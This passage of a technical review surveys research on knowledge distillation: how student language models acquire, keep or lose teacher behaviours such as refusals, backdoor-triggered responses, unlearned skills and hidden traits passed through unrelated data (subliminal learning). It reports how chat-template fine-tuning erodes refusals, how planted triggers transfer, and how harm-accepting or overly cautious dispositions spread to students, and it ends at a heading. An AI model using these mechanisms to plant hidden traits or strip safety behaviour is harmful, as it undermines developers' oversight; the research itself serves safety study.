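Some students have learned a task from inputs unrelated to it. *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data* (2019) reported that a teacher's knowledge of how classes relate could pass to a student through unlabelled images from a different distribution. Nayak and colleagues trained a student of a digit classifier using only the teacher's labels for random noise images, and it scored 81.6% on real digits. The same approach gave 14.4% on the ten-class photographs, where guessing would give 10%.

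The difference came partly from how the teachers classified the noise. The photograph teacher put most of the noise images into a few classes, so the student had few examples of the others to learn from. The researchers therefore selected noise images so that the teacher's answers were spread about evenly across the classes. This raised the digit student to 92.9% and the photograph student to 31.3%. Rotating, flipping and otherwise varying the selected images during training raised the photograph student further, to 67.4%.

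Natural images worked better still. With a balanced mixture of house-number photographs and miscellaneous pictures, the photograph student reached 79.2%, close to the 81.8% of a student distilled on the teacher's own training images. Some of the miscellaneous pictures may have belonged to the target classes, but a mixture of house numbers and celebrity faces, which do not overlap with those classes, still gave 75.9%.

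Each balanced set contains inputs that draw every one of the teacher's answers, even though the sets look unrelated to the task to a person. The counterpart for refusal would be a set of odd prompts, not necessarily dangerous ones, that the teacher happens to refuse. A collection of mathematics questions would contain few such prompts or none. It is also unclear whether a student trained on refusals of odd prompts would refuse a real request about pathogens, since the image classifiers had only ten or a hundred possible answers and the balanced sets covered all of them.

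### Responses that ordinary data leave behind

In the ImageNet experiments by Lee, Kim and colleagues, students lost a planted response to an artificial pattern but kept responses to patterns that already occurred in the clean images. This happened even though the students learned from soft labels at a temperature of 4. For three other artificial patterns, the response rate also fell, from at least 97% in the teacher to below 1% in the student. The loss did not show in accuracy on ordinary images, which was 71.0% for the student that had lost the first response and 70.5% for a student whose teacher never had a planted response.

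A measurement inside the networks suggests why soft labels helped with the missing 3 but not here. The researchers identified the channels, or groups of internal features, that contributed most to each planted response, then ranked them by their contribution on 20,000 ordinary images. The channels for artificial patterns ranked between the 1st and 22nd percentiles, while those for natural patterns ranked between the 28th and 79th. An ordinary digit activates some of the features that make up a 3, and the teacher's labels vary accordingly. But an ordinary photograph barely activates the features behind an artificial pattern, so its label holds almost no information about the response.

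Lee, Kim and colleagues also distilled on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. When the subset included the class named by the planted response, students gave that response at least 94% of the time. Without that class, the rate was zero, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 88%. This is further evidence that the data must cover the behaviour, though a low bias for the absent class, as in the digit experiment, could also explain the zero rate.

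Students distilled on computer-generated images gave the planted response at least 94% of the time, even though they classified only about 15% of ordinary photographs correctly. In a smaller pair of networks, reducing the weight on the teacher's labels from 0.7 to 0.5 cut the response rate from 95% to 53% for one pattern, but only from 99% to 95% for another.

### Abilities that the teacher's outputs do not show

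Behrens and Zdeborová's teachers would have output the held-out facts if prompted, but a teacher can also have an ability that it no longer shows on any ordinary input. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They used unlearning, which trains a model to stop using some knowledge or skill.

Researchers pre-trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, planning to then remove its ability in Korean. They also trained a comparison model, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on text in both languages. One student started from random weights and the other from the bilingual model's weights. Both matched the oracle almost exactly, so no one could have distinguished them by their ordinary outputs.

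A relearning test distinguished the two students. The researchers trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, tried several learning rates, and compared each model's fastest recovery. If a student has lost the skill, it should learn Korean about as slowly as the oracle, which never had it. The student that started from random weights did, but the one that started from the bilingual model learned much faster, which means its weights still held a good part of the skill. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern.

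Training an oracle usually takes too much compute, so the researchers repeated the test with teachers that had been through standard unlearning. When retrained, these teachers recovered the skill quickly, but fresh students distilled from them took longer, in some cases almost as long as a model that had never had it. The transfer sets included the unwanted material, so the students were trained directly to copy the teachers' failure at it.

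Lee, Foote and colleagues propose a method called UNDO, which saves computation by starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of from random weights. UNDO shrinks the copy's weights, adds random noise, and then distils until performance recovers. More damage made the unlearned skill harder to relearn but required longer distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. The advantage was less clear on a pre-trained model with two billion weights. The researchers distilled that model on only 0.015% as much text as its pre-training had used, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by almost five percentage points.

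The same reasoning should apply to behaviours that developers want to keep. If earlier training has suppressed a teacher's refusals without erasing them, a student trained from scratch on its outputs probably won't acquire the suppressed behaviour. A student that already refused before distillation may retain that behaviour in a form that brief training could revive, even if it has stopped refusing.

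### Harmless instructions and students that already refuse

The study by Budathoki and colleagues is about preserving refusal in student models with two or three billion weights. The students already refused most harmful requests, and the transfer set, a public collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions, did not exercise refusal.

The researchers varied the prompt template, the fixed formatting around a message. Chat models normally receive special markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. One version of the training data included these markers, and the other presented the same content as plain text. All the main tests used the chat format, which is also what a deployed model would use.

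With the chat template, the compliance of the student from Google's Gemma family with harmful requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. With plain text, it rose only to 19.2%. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, compliance by the student from Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the chat template, but only to 17.8% with plain text. The student from Meta's Llama family became much more compliant in both formats, going from 12.2% on HarmBench to 29.8% with plain text and 39.8% with the chat template.

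The researchers then gave the teacher and student different templates to find out whose template mattered. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the student complied with.

| Student's template | Teacher's template | Gemma on SORRY-Bench | Llama on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Plain | Plain | 19.2% | 29.8% |
| Plain | Chat | 16.9% | 11.4% |
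| Chat | Plain | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4% | 39.8% |

Most of the damage seems to require the teacher's and student's templates to match. This reading fits the figures better than that of Budathoki and colleagues, who identify the student's template as the main driver. With a plain-text teacher, moving the Gemma student to the chat template made almost no difference, and moving the Llama student lowered the rate. No experiment in the study explains why a mismatched teacher would keep a student close to its original behaviour.

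The damage also occurs without a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions in the chat template took the Gemma student to 53.2% on SORRY-Bench, about the same as distillation. On HarmBench, the Llama student lost more from distillation than from fine-tuning, so the teacher may add to the harm in some models. But these results are little evidence that the students were copying a teacher's willingness to comply.

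The loss was also visible in the models' internal activations. The researchers averaged each model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and called the difference its "refusal direction". After plain-text distillation, this direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the original, where 1 means no change. After distillation with the chat template, the similarity was between 0.53 and 0.75, and harmful and harmless prompts had become harder to separate.

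Plain-text training looks less protective when the test is also in plain text. In that test, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation, and the Qwen student's rate rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. Part of the apparent protection therefore came from training in one format and testing in another. Distillation also raised the Gemma student's score for following ordinary instructions less with plain text (from 22.4 to 23.6) than with the chat template (from 22.4 to 30.2). The study used LoRA throughout, so the size of these effects might differ under full fine-tuning.

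### Copying refusals from a safer teacher

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, studied whether a student model could acquire refusals, rather than whether it could keep them. Their teacher, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion weights and learned about safety during pre-training from web text that its developers had rewritten to include refusals and explanations of harm. The main student was the same size but had standard pre-training and had not yet learned to refuse. The transfer prompts came from the teacher's safety material, so they did exercise refusal. During distillation, the student also trained on instruction data that included safe answers to harmful requests.

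The researchers wanted the student's refusals to survive later training, so they measured its compliance with harmful requests before and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, after the usual safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Student with the usual safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
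| Student distilled off-policy from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student distilled on-policy from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Student distilled on-policy from a model with standard pre-training and the usual safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% |

In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. Both students of SafeLM refused almost everything at first, so a test at that stage would have found little difference between them. Only the on-policy student kept most of its refusals after the mathematics training. On-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training did not give the same protection.

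Shang and colleagues attribute the gap to the states that training covers. A safe teacher rarely writes the first half of a harmful answer, so off-policy data seldom show the student how to stop partway through one. In on-policy distillation, the student sometimes begins such an answer, and training on the teacher's probabilities steers it away from continuing. On harmful prompts, the on-policy student lowered the probability of harmful words far more than the off-policy student did. However, the on-policy version used reverse KL and the off-policy version used forward KL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who writes the text.

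The benefit shrank as the teacher and student became less alike. A three-billion-parameter Llama student reached 11.6% after the mathematics training, compared with 18.7% for its counterpart with ordinary safety training. The benefit also shrank when the later data were harmful. Once 20% of the fine-tuning examples contained harmful answers, the on-policy student did about as badly as the one with ordinary safety training, while the teacher remained much safer. All these safety results come from a single safety-pretrained teacher.

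### Predicting what will transfer

Two facts give a first prediction for a conditional behaviour: whether the transfer set exercises it, and whether the student already has it.

| Transfer set exercises it | Student already has it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The student acquires it |
| No | No | The student lacks it, unless the teacher's labels on other inputs vary with the condition and the recipe keeps that variation |
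| Yes | Yes | The student keeps it and moves towards the teacher's version |
| No | Yes | The outcome depends on the weights that the behaviour shares with the new task, and only a test can settle it |

In the opening example, a smaller model straight from pre-training belongs in the second row, so the team should expect it not to refuse. A finished chatbot belongs in the last row.

The first row is less certain when the student gets only text. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) studied language models with a planted refusal that a trigger in the prompt sets off, and included triggered prompts in the transfer set. Students from the Qwen family refused on the trigger 95% of the time after distillation with the teacher's probabilities, but 62% of the time after training on its text alone. Students trained without a teacher, on the same prompts but with human-written answers to the ordinary ones,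 refused on the trigger about 10% of the time, no more often than on control prompts. The paper suggests that text from a model of the same family is easier to fit and so leaves the student more capacity for the few triggered examples. The number of examples that exercise a behaviour therefore does not guarantee that a student learns it.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) is an exception to the third row. It trained students on a safe teacher's answers to jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), and the students became less safe. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, complied with about 3% of the prompts. Two proposed explanations are that distillation magnified these small flaws and that the training made the students lose some of their earlier alignment, as fine-tuning on harmless data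 can.

The second row has exceptions in both directions. Students learned the missing digit and the memorised facts from labels for other inputs, but they may not have learned the photograph classes in Nayak and colleagues' test at all. For language models, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that students trained on sampled text inherited little of a triggered refusal that was nearly perfect in the teacher, while students trained on the teacher's scores could inherit substantially more. Students did inherit behaviour associated with benchmark tests, even when their training data were only number sequences that the teacher had written.

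The table is also a poor guide to dispositions, because a student can learn them from ordinary answers. Students generally acquired the attitudes to harm that Tang and Yen studied even when their transfer sets contained no harmful requests or refusals. Starting from the same weights as the teacher can also help a student pick up the teacher's traits from unrelated data.

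## How unrelated data can carry a teacher's trait

A student can pick up a trait from a teacher's answers even when nothing in those answers refers to it. In the best-known demonstration, a language model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a copy of the model trained on those lists starts naming the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. A tendency to refuse dangerous requests might likewise pass through answers about algebra, in which case a team would have less reason to worry about what its transfer set leaves out.

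### The number experiment

Follow-up studies mostly keep to the original procedure. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it roughly as follows.

1. The researchers give a teacher a trait, most simply through a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. It might tell the model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
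2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short sequences, for example to add more three-digit random numbers after 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the rest. The student is a fresh copy of the same model and never sees the system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

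A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait, shows how much of any change comes from number training itself.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion weights, they found it for only a few animals, including cats and pandas. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Attempts to pass a trait between different base models mostly failed, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

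Nearly all of this work concerns preferences for animals, trees or colours. These preferences are closer to dispositions than to conditional behaviours such as refusal.

### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights θ₀, and that a little extra training has moved the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each of the model's outputs on an input x changes when each weight changes. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs on x differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student now takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights move by

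step = η JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

Δ · step = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever x is. To this approximation, the product is zero only if the teacher's extra training left its outputs on x unchanged. Replacing squared error with KL divergence puts another matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the result still cannot be negative. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. As *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts it, a small enough imitation step on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss.

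A model with two weights illustrates how much of a trait the student might acquire. The task output depends only on the first weight, so its gradient is (1, 0). The trait score has gradient (0.6, 0.8), and the teacher's weights have moved 0.1 in that direction, so Δ = (0.06, 0.08). This raises the teacher's trait score by 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.1 and its task output by 0.06. The student matches the task output by raising its first weight by 0.06, after which the task provides no further training signal. The student's trait score has then risen by 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036, which is 36% of the teacher's gain.

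The guarantee covers the teacher's movement as a whole, not each of its traits. A trait with gradient (0, 1) would have risen by 0.08 in the teacher and not at all in the student. A trait with gradient (−0.6, 0.8) would have risen by 0.028 in the teacher but fallen by 0.036 in the student, even though the student moved towards the teacher. Like the linear student that Dang and colleagues analysed, this student closes only the part of the gap that the data cover.

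The argument also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. A student that starts from different weights differs from the teacher in many ways unrelated to the trait, and its J connects outputs to weights differently, so the inner product could have either sign. Strictly, the argument also doesn't cover a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because a prompt doesn't change any weights. It applies to such a teacher only if some small weight change would have much the same effect as the prompt.

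Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest an explanation for why the starting point matters. A teacher's preference for owls shifts its choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights, and the numbers pass on that preference only if the student's weights have the same connections. The alternative is that the numbers carry meaning, as when a model that loves cats writes more nines because cats have nine lives. To compare the two explanations, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise should obscure meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. This supports the explanation based on accidental connections, though it does not rule out some contribution from meaning.

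### The argument over many steps

The derivation does not cover a whole training run, because the student is no longer at θ₀ after its first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whole runs with a digit experiment from the original study. Their network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using only the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never saw a digit or a digit label. It still classified an average of 55.3% of test digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

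At each step, the researchers compared the gradient of the imitation task with the gradient that would improve digit reading. Their cosine similarity was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 0 means the gradients are at right angles. The researchers then repeated the training and removed from each step any component that would have improved digit reading. Accuracy dropped to 10.1%, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. So the weak alignment seems to cause the transfer in this network. However, the intervention kept the steps that made digit reading worse, which may account for some of the drop.

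A student can therefore do equally well on its training task with or without the teacher's trait, so the training loss would not show whether the student had acquired it.

### Which features of the numbers carry the trait

Zur and colleagues proposed early on that particular numbers carry the trait. A language model's output layer has to represent a large vocabulary in far fewer dimensions, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of an unrelated token, such as "087". Training on the number could then raise the probability of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues later found that the trait still transferred when the training excluded these entangled tokens.

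Nief and colleagues pointed to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would continue a sequence differently. At most positions the prompt largely determines the next number, but at a few, several numbers are about equally plausible and a slight bias decides between them. The researchers reported that leaving the divergence tokens out of the student's loss eliminated the transfer of the trait. This fits the derivation, in which positions where teacher and student already agree contribute nothing.

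How much the order of the numbers matters seems to depend on the model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small base models, which have had pre-training but no chat training. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw at those frequencies. The new sequences had no meaningful order and no relation to the prompt. They still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models with 160 million weights, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion weights. In earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced transfer.

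Neither account explains how training on numbers produces a preference for an animal. Blank and colleagues propose that the preference is transferred through a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They measured how a cat prompt shifted the teacher's activations on average, and found that training on the numbers had shifted the student's activations in a closely aligned direction. Undoing the student's shift along the student's own direction removed more than half of the trait. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

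The account also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the vector's ability to make an untrained model prefer an animal correlated at 0.75 with how well that preference transferred. For the four animals where steering had no effect, the preference did not transfer at all.

Some evidence counts against this as a general mechanism. Hadley and Gultepe compared students of teachers biased by a steering vector with students of prompted teachers. The steered teachers' students had activations that shifted along the vector, mainly at the layer where it had been applied to the teacher. The prompted teachers' students showed no such shift, although they acquired the preference about as well or better. The disagreement with Blank and colleagues may come partly from the choice of vector, since Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from prompts about animals, while Blank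 and colleagues used the system prompt's effect on number tasks. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers. Tang and colleagues found that steering strength no longer predicted transfer once they controlled for how strongly the teacher showed the preference.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

The rank of LoRA's add-on, which is the number of columns in the thin matrix B, limits how complicated a change it can make. Nief and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B rose and then fell as the rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning, and they concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in three chat models. Nor did they see any with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD),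 which uses one learning rate for all weights, whereas the usual optimiser, Adam, adapts the step size for each weight.

Other researchers have found transfer under conditions that these results seem to rule out. Tang and colleagues obtained it in Pythia with full fine-tuning and plain SGD together. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) biased their teachers with a steering vector trained to produce the target answer. The trait passed to students in four chat models of about three to seven billion weights, both with full fine-tuning and, in separate runs, with plain SGD. When the teachers were prompted instead, the effect was meaningful in only one of the four models.

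The experiments by Morgulis and Hewitt count against explaining the conflict by the tiny size of Tang and colleagues' main models or their lack of chat training. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, rules out that explanation for full fine-tuning. Feng used the same seven-billion-weight chat model as Nief and colleagues, with prompted teachers, and reproduced their rise and fall at their learning rate. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, the low ranks also transferred the trait. The highest rank and full fine-tuning still showed no transfer with 10,000 examples, but every LoRA rank succeeded with 250,000, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew towards a million.

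The high ranks were limited by the variety of the data, not by training time. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times produced less transfer than showing the student 25,800 different examples twice. This would be expected if divergence tokens carry the signal, because repetition adds no new divergence tokens, but it does not explain why low ranks need so few.

Differences in measurement may explain another part of the conflict. Nief and colleagues counted how often an animal appeared in sampled answers, while Tang and colleagues measured the animal's probability directly. In one of Feng's successful full fine-tuning runs, the sampled rate stayed near zero for a thousand steps while the probability of "cat" was already rising smoothly. The usual sampling settings exclude tokens below a certain cut-off, so a preference can grow without appearing in the answers. It is unknown whether this happened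 in the runs that Nief and colleagues reported as negative.

Whether traits transfer under plain SGD is still disputed. Blank and colleagues tuned plain SGD carefully but could not reproduce another group's report of transfer. A failure to find transfer is weak evidence unless the researchers have searched widely over training settings. For instance, Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe tuned their settings for each model, used three times as much data, and found that students based on the 8-billion-parameter version reached close to 100% for the target animal.

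Nief and colleagues found that the student's new preference depended largely on words that happened to be in every training example, which is more troubling for anyone who hopes to use the effect. Qwen has a default system prompt that states its name and its maker. A student trained and tested with this prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of answers at the best rank. With an empty system prompt at test time, the same student named it in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers switched the LoRA add-on off at the word "Qwen" and left it on everywhere else, most of the effect on cats and eagles disappeared.

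### Teachers and students from different pre-training runs

Tang and colleagues also tested whether shared initial weights are necessary. They ran thousands of distillations with different settings, using sets of models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their pre-training data, or both. The table gives the share of runs in which the student's probability for the target animal was higher than every control student's, and the median gain among those runs.

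| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |

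Far more runs beat every control than chance would allow, in every row, so a shared start is not strictly necessary. This doesn't contradict the one-step argument, which gives a condition under which transfer should happen and not the only one. But the medians leave out all the runs that failed to beat the controls, so in the fourth row they describe the best fifth of the results. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that had damaged the students' general language ability. (Ordinary text can carry a preference between model families more readily than numbers can.)

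Tang and colleagues used soft labels instead, running on-policy distillation with prompts from ordinary text and a teacher biased towards bears. Students acquired the preference whether or not they shared initial weights with the teacher, and sharing them gave no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer came through an explicit signal, because the teacher raised the probability of "bear" at many positions even though the text never mentioned bears. When the researchers kept only the ten most probable tokens at each position and left animal names out of the loss, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply. Almost none remained in a similar test with a 160-million-weight Pythia as the teacher and a 410-million-weight Pythia as the student.

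Transfer also depends on the direction of distillation. The 160-million-weight Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion weights, but little of theirs transferred to it. Most teams distil from a large model into a small one.

### Students of students

Companies increasingly train models on text from models that learned from model-written text, so a trait might have to survive several rounds of training. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had each one write number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on each model's numbers, had that student write numbers for the next student, and continued for ten generations.

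The three teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first generation of students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 attempts. Most of the loss came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its activations were still shifted in the direction of the original teachers'. Adding a tenth-generation student's shift to the original model's activations made that model mention owls even without the system prompt, so the trait was suppressed in the students rather than erased.

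These chains were a favourable sample. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three because an unusually large share of the teacher's answers passed the numbers-only filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight teachers that differed only in random seed and all mentioned owls every time. One teacher answered mostly in words, which left so little usable data that its trait disappeared. Every student also started from the same original weights, which is the easiest case for transfer.

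### Attempts to block the transfer

Most work on controlling subliminal learning aims to stop it, and the results show that common training safeguards could easily remove a wanted trait too. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tests "liminal training", which adds a KL penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's during the first pass through the data and then fades to zero. Averaged over five models, the penalty reduced the gain in the target animal's probability from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2 on number sequences. When the teacher wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, the gain fell from 3.32 points to 0.85, while the students improved in mathematics by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. This loss varied by model, and the Llama model's improvement was 7.3 points smaller with the penalty.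 Paraphrasing the prompts or freezing some layers worked less consistently.

Kitkana and Arora found that the same method only delayed the transfer in the digit network. The final accuracy was 49.0% with the penalty and 55.3% without it. They suggest that the penalty weakens the alignment between the two gradients early on but does not remove it, so the student catches up as the penalty fades.

Someone who knows the trait can counter it more directly by masking divergence tokens, removing the steering vector, or including the trait's system prompt in the training examples so that the student doesn't need to absorb the trait itself. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for when nobody knows what the trait is. One teacher generates datasets for several tasks, and a separate copy of the same base model is fine-tuned on each.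 The tasks need different skills, but a trait of the teacher should change the weights in much the same way each time. The method averages the weight changes, reduces the directions in which they differ, and treats what is left as the trait. Amplifying that direction reveals what it does, and subtracting it removes the animal preference with almost no effect on the tasks. The method always returns some direction, so a person still has to judge whether it is a trait or a skill the tasks share.

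Filtering the data is less dependable. *A balloon effect* (2026) reports that fixing the values that carried a trait did not make students independent of their teacher, although a wider ban reduced transfer to 26% of its original size. Filtering may even add to the signal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), filters rejected between 39% and 84% of the biased teachers' outputs in three settings but almost none of the controls', so the selection of surviving prompts could have contained information about the trait. This cannot fully explain the transfer, because it persisted in larger models whose filters kept most of the data.

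### Whether a team could rely on it

Training a student on a teacher's unrelated data is not a reliable way to preserve a refusal. If the student inherited a refusal of pathogen requests only as well as Vo and colleagues' first generation inherited an interest in owls, it would already miss a requirement to decline 99% of those requests.

The student may acquire a neighbouring trait instead of the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with 30 different traits in each of 30 experimental conditions and measured the change in every trait. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. This hardly matters for colours, but a student that picked up a general reluctance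 to answer instead of a specific refusal might turn down harmless biology questions and still answer some dangerous ones.

The strength of a trait in the teacher does not reliably predict how strongly students acquire it. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on invented documents. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start left the teachers about equally biased, but substantially reduced the preference their students acquired. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the strength of transfer in models that also process images varies with the animal, the model and how the teacher samples its numbers.

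Conditional behaviours may be especially unlikely to transfer through unrelated data. If Blank and colleagues are right, a trait transfers when it shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction even on unrelated prompts. An instruction to love cats does that, but a rule that applies only to questions about pathogens might barely shift them while the teacher is solving equations. None of these experiments tested such a rule. The closest evidence comes from *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, in which students trained on sampled text inherited little of a triggered refusal.

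Traits transfer best when the student starts from the same weights as its teacher and trains on a large, varied set of the teacher's answers, with the same system prompt it will have in deployment. Even then, a team can't count on the student learning refusals unless the data includes them.

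## Distilling a general disposition through ordinary task answers

Lists of numbers are artificial training data for a student. Most teams distil on useful answers, such as worked solutions to science questions, and choose a teacher for the quality of those answers. Tang and Yen examined whether a student trained this way also picks up its teacher's attitude to harm.

The researchers made the two opposed teachers described earlier from 22 short scenarios, each with a cautious and an uncautious ending. In one, a change carries a two percent chance of injury, and the speaker either holds the change until the risk is gone or treats two percent as low enough to go ahead. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B towards the cautious endings and another towards the uncautious ones. Harm avoidance did not change significantly in a control copy trained on pairs about neutral matters, such as units and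 date formats. This check mattered because, in a pilot with agree-or-disagree statements, training on neutral statements had reproduced more than half of the apparent change in attitude.

All versions of the teacher then answered 16,364 science and technology questions. The researchers kept only the questions that every version got right at least once, and used each version's first correct answer. This left 6,943 questions, with no harmful requests or refusals in the data. The students were three chat models with seven or eight billion weights, none of which started from the same weights as the teacher.

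### How far the attitude travelled

In one test scenario, an AI that runs a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table shows how often each student avoided the harmful option in such scenarios. The lower half shows results from repeating the experiment with teachers based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

| Teacher model | Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
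|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 44.3% |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 30.7% |

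The two Qwen3-32B teachers differed by 31.4 percentage points. Their Qwen2.5-7B students differed by 27.7 points and their Granite students by 23.5, so these students acquired most of the difference. Two further random seeds gave smaller gaps, 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite, so the first runs somewhat overstate the typical gap. The difference was not visible in accuracy on held-out science questions, where the harm-avoiding teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student scored 56.0% and the harm-accepting teacher's scored 57.9%.

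A team that compared its student only with the same model before distillation could easily misread these results. Ministral initially avoided harm in 14% of scenarios, and learning from the harm-accepting teacher raised that rate by five points because even that teacher avoided harm in 25% of scenarios. The team would see the improvement without knowing that the original teacher would have raised the rate by eleven points.

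The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more reluctant to pursue their goal when only property was at stake. In those control scenarios, the rate at which they chose the option that served their goal fell from 93.5% to 85.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 94.7% to 81.7% for Granite. They had learned a different trade-off between caution and their goal, which led them to give up the goal in some cases where caution protected nobody.

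The Mistral teachers had much less influence. They differed from each other by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers did, but their students differed by 13.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 in Ministral and 0.3 in Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. Until someone does, a team can't predict from a teacher's attitude alone how much of it a given student will acquire.

### What happened to refusals and tool use

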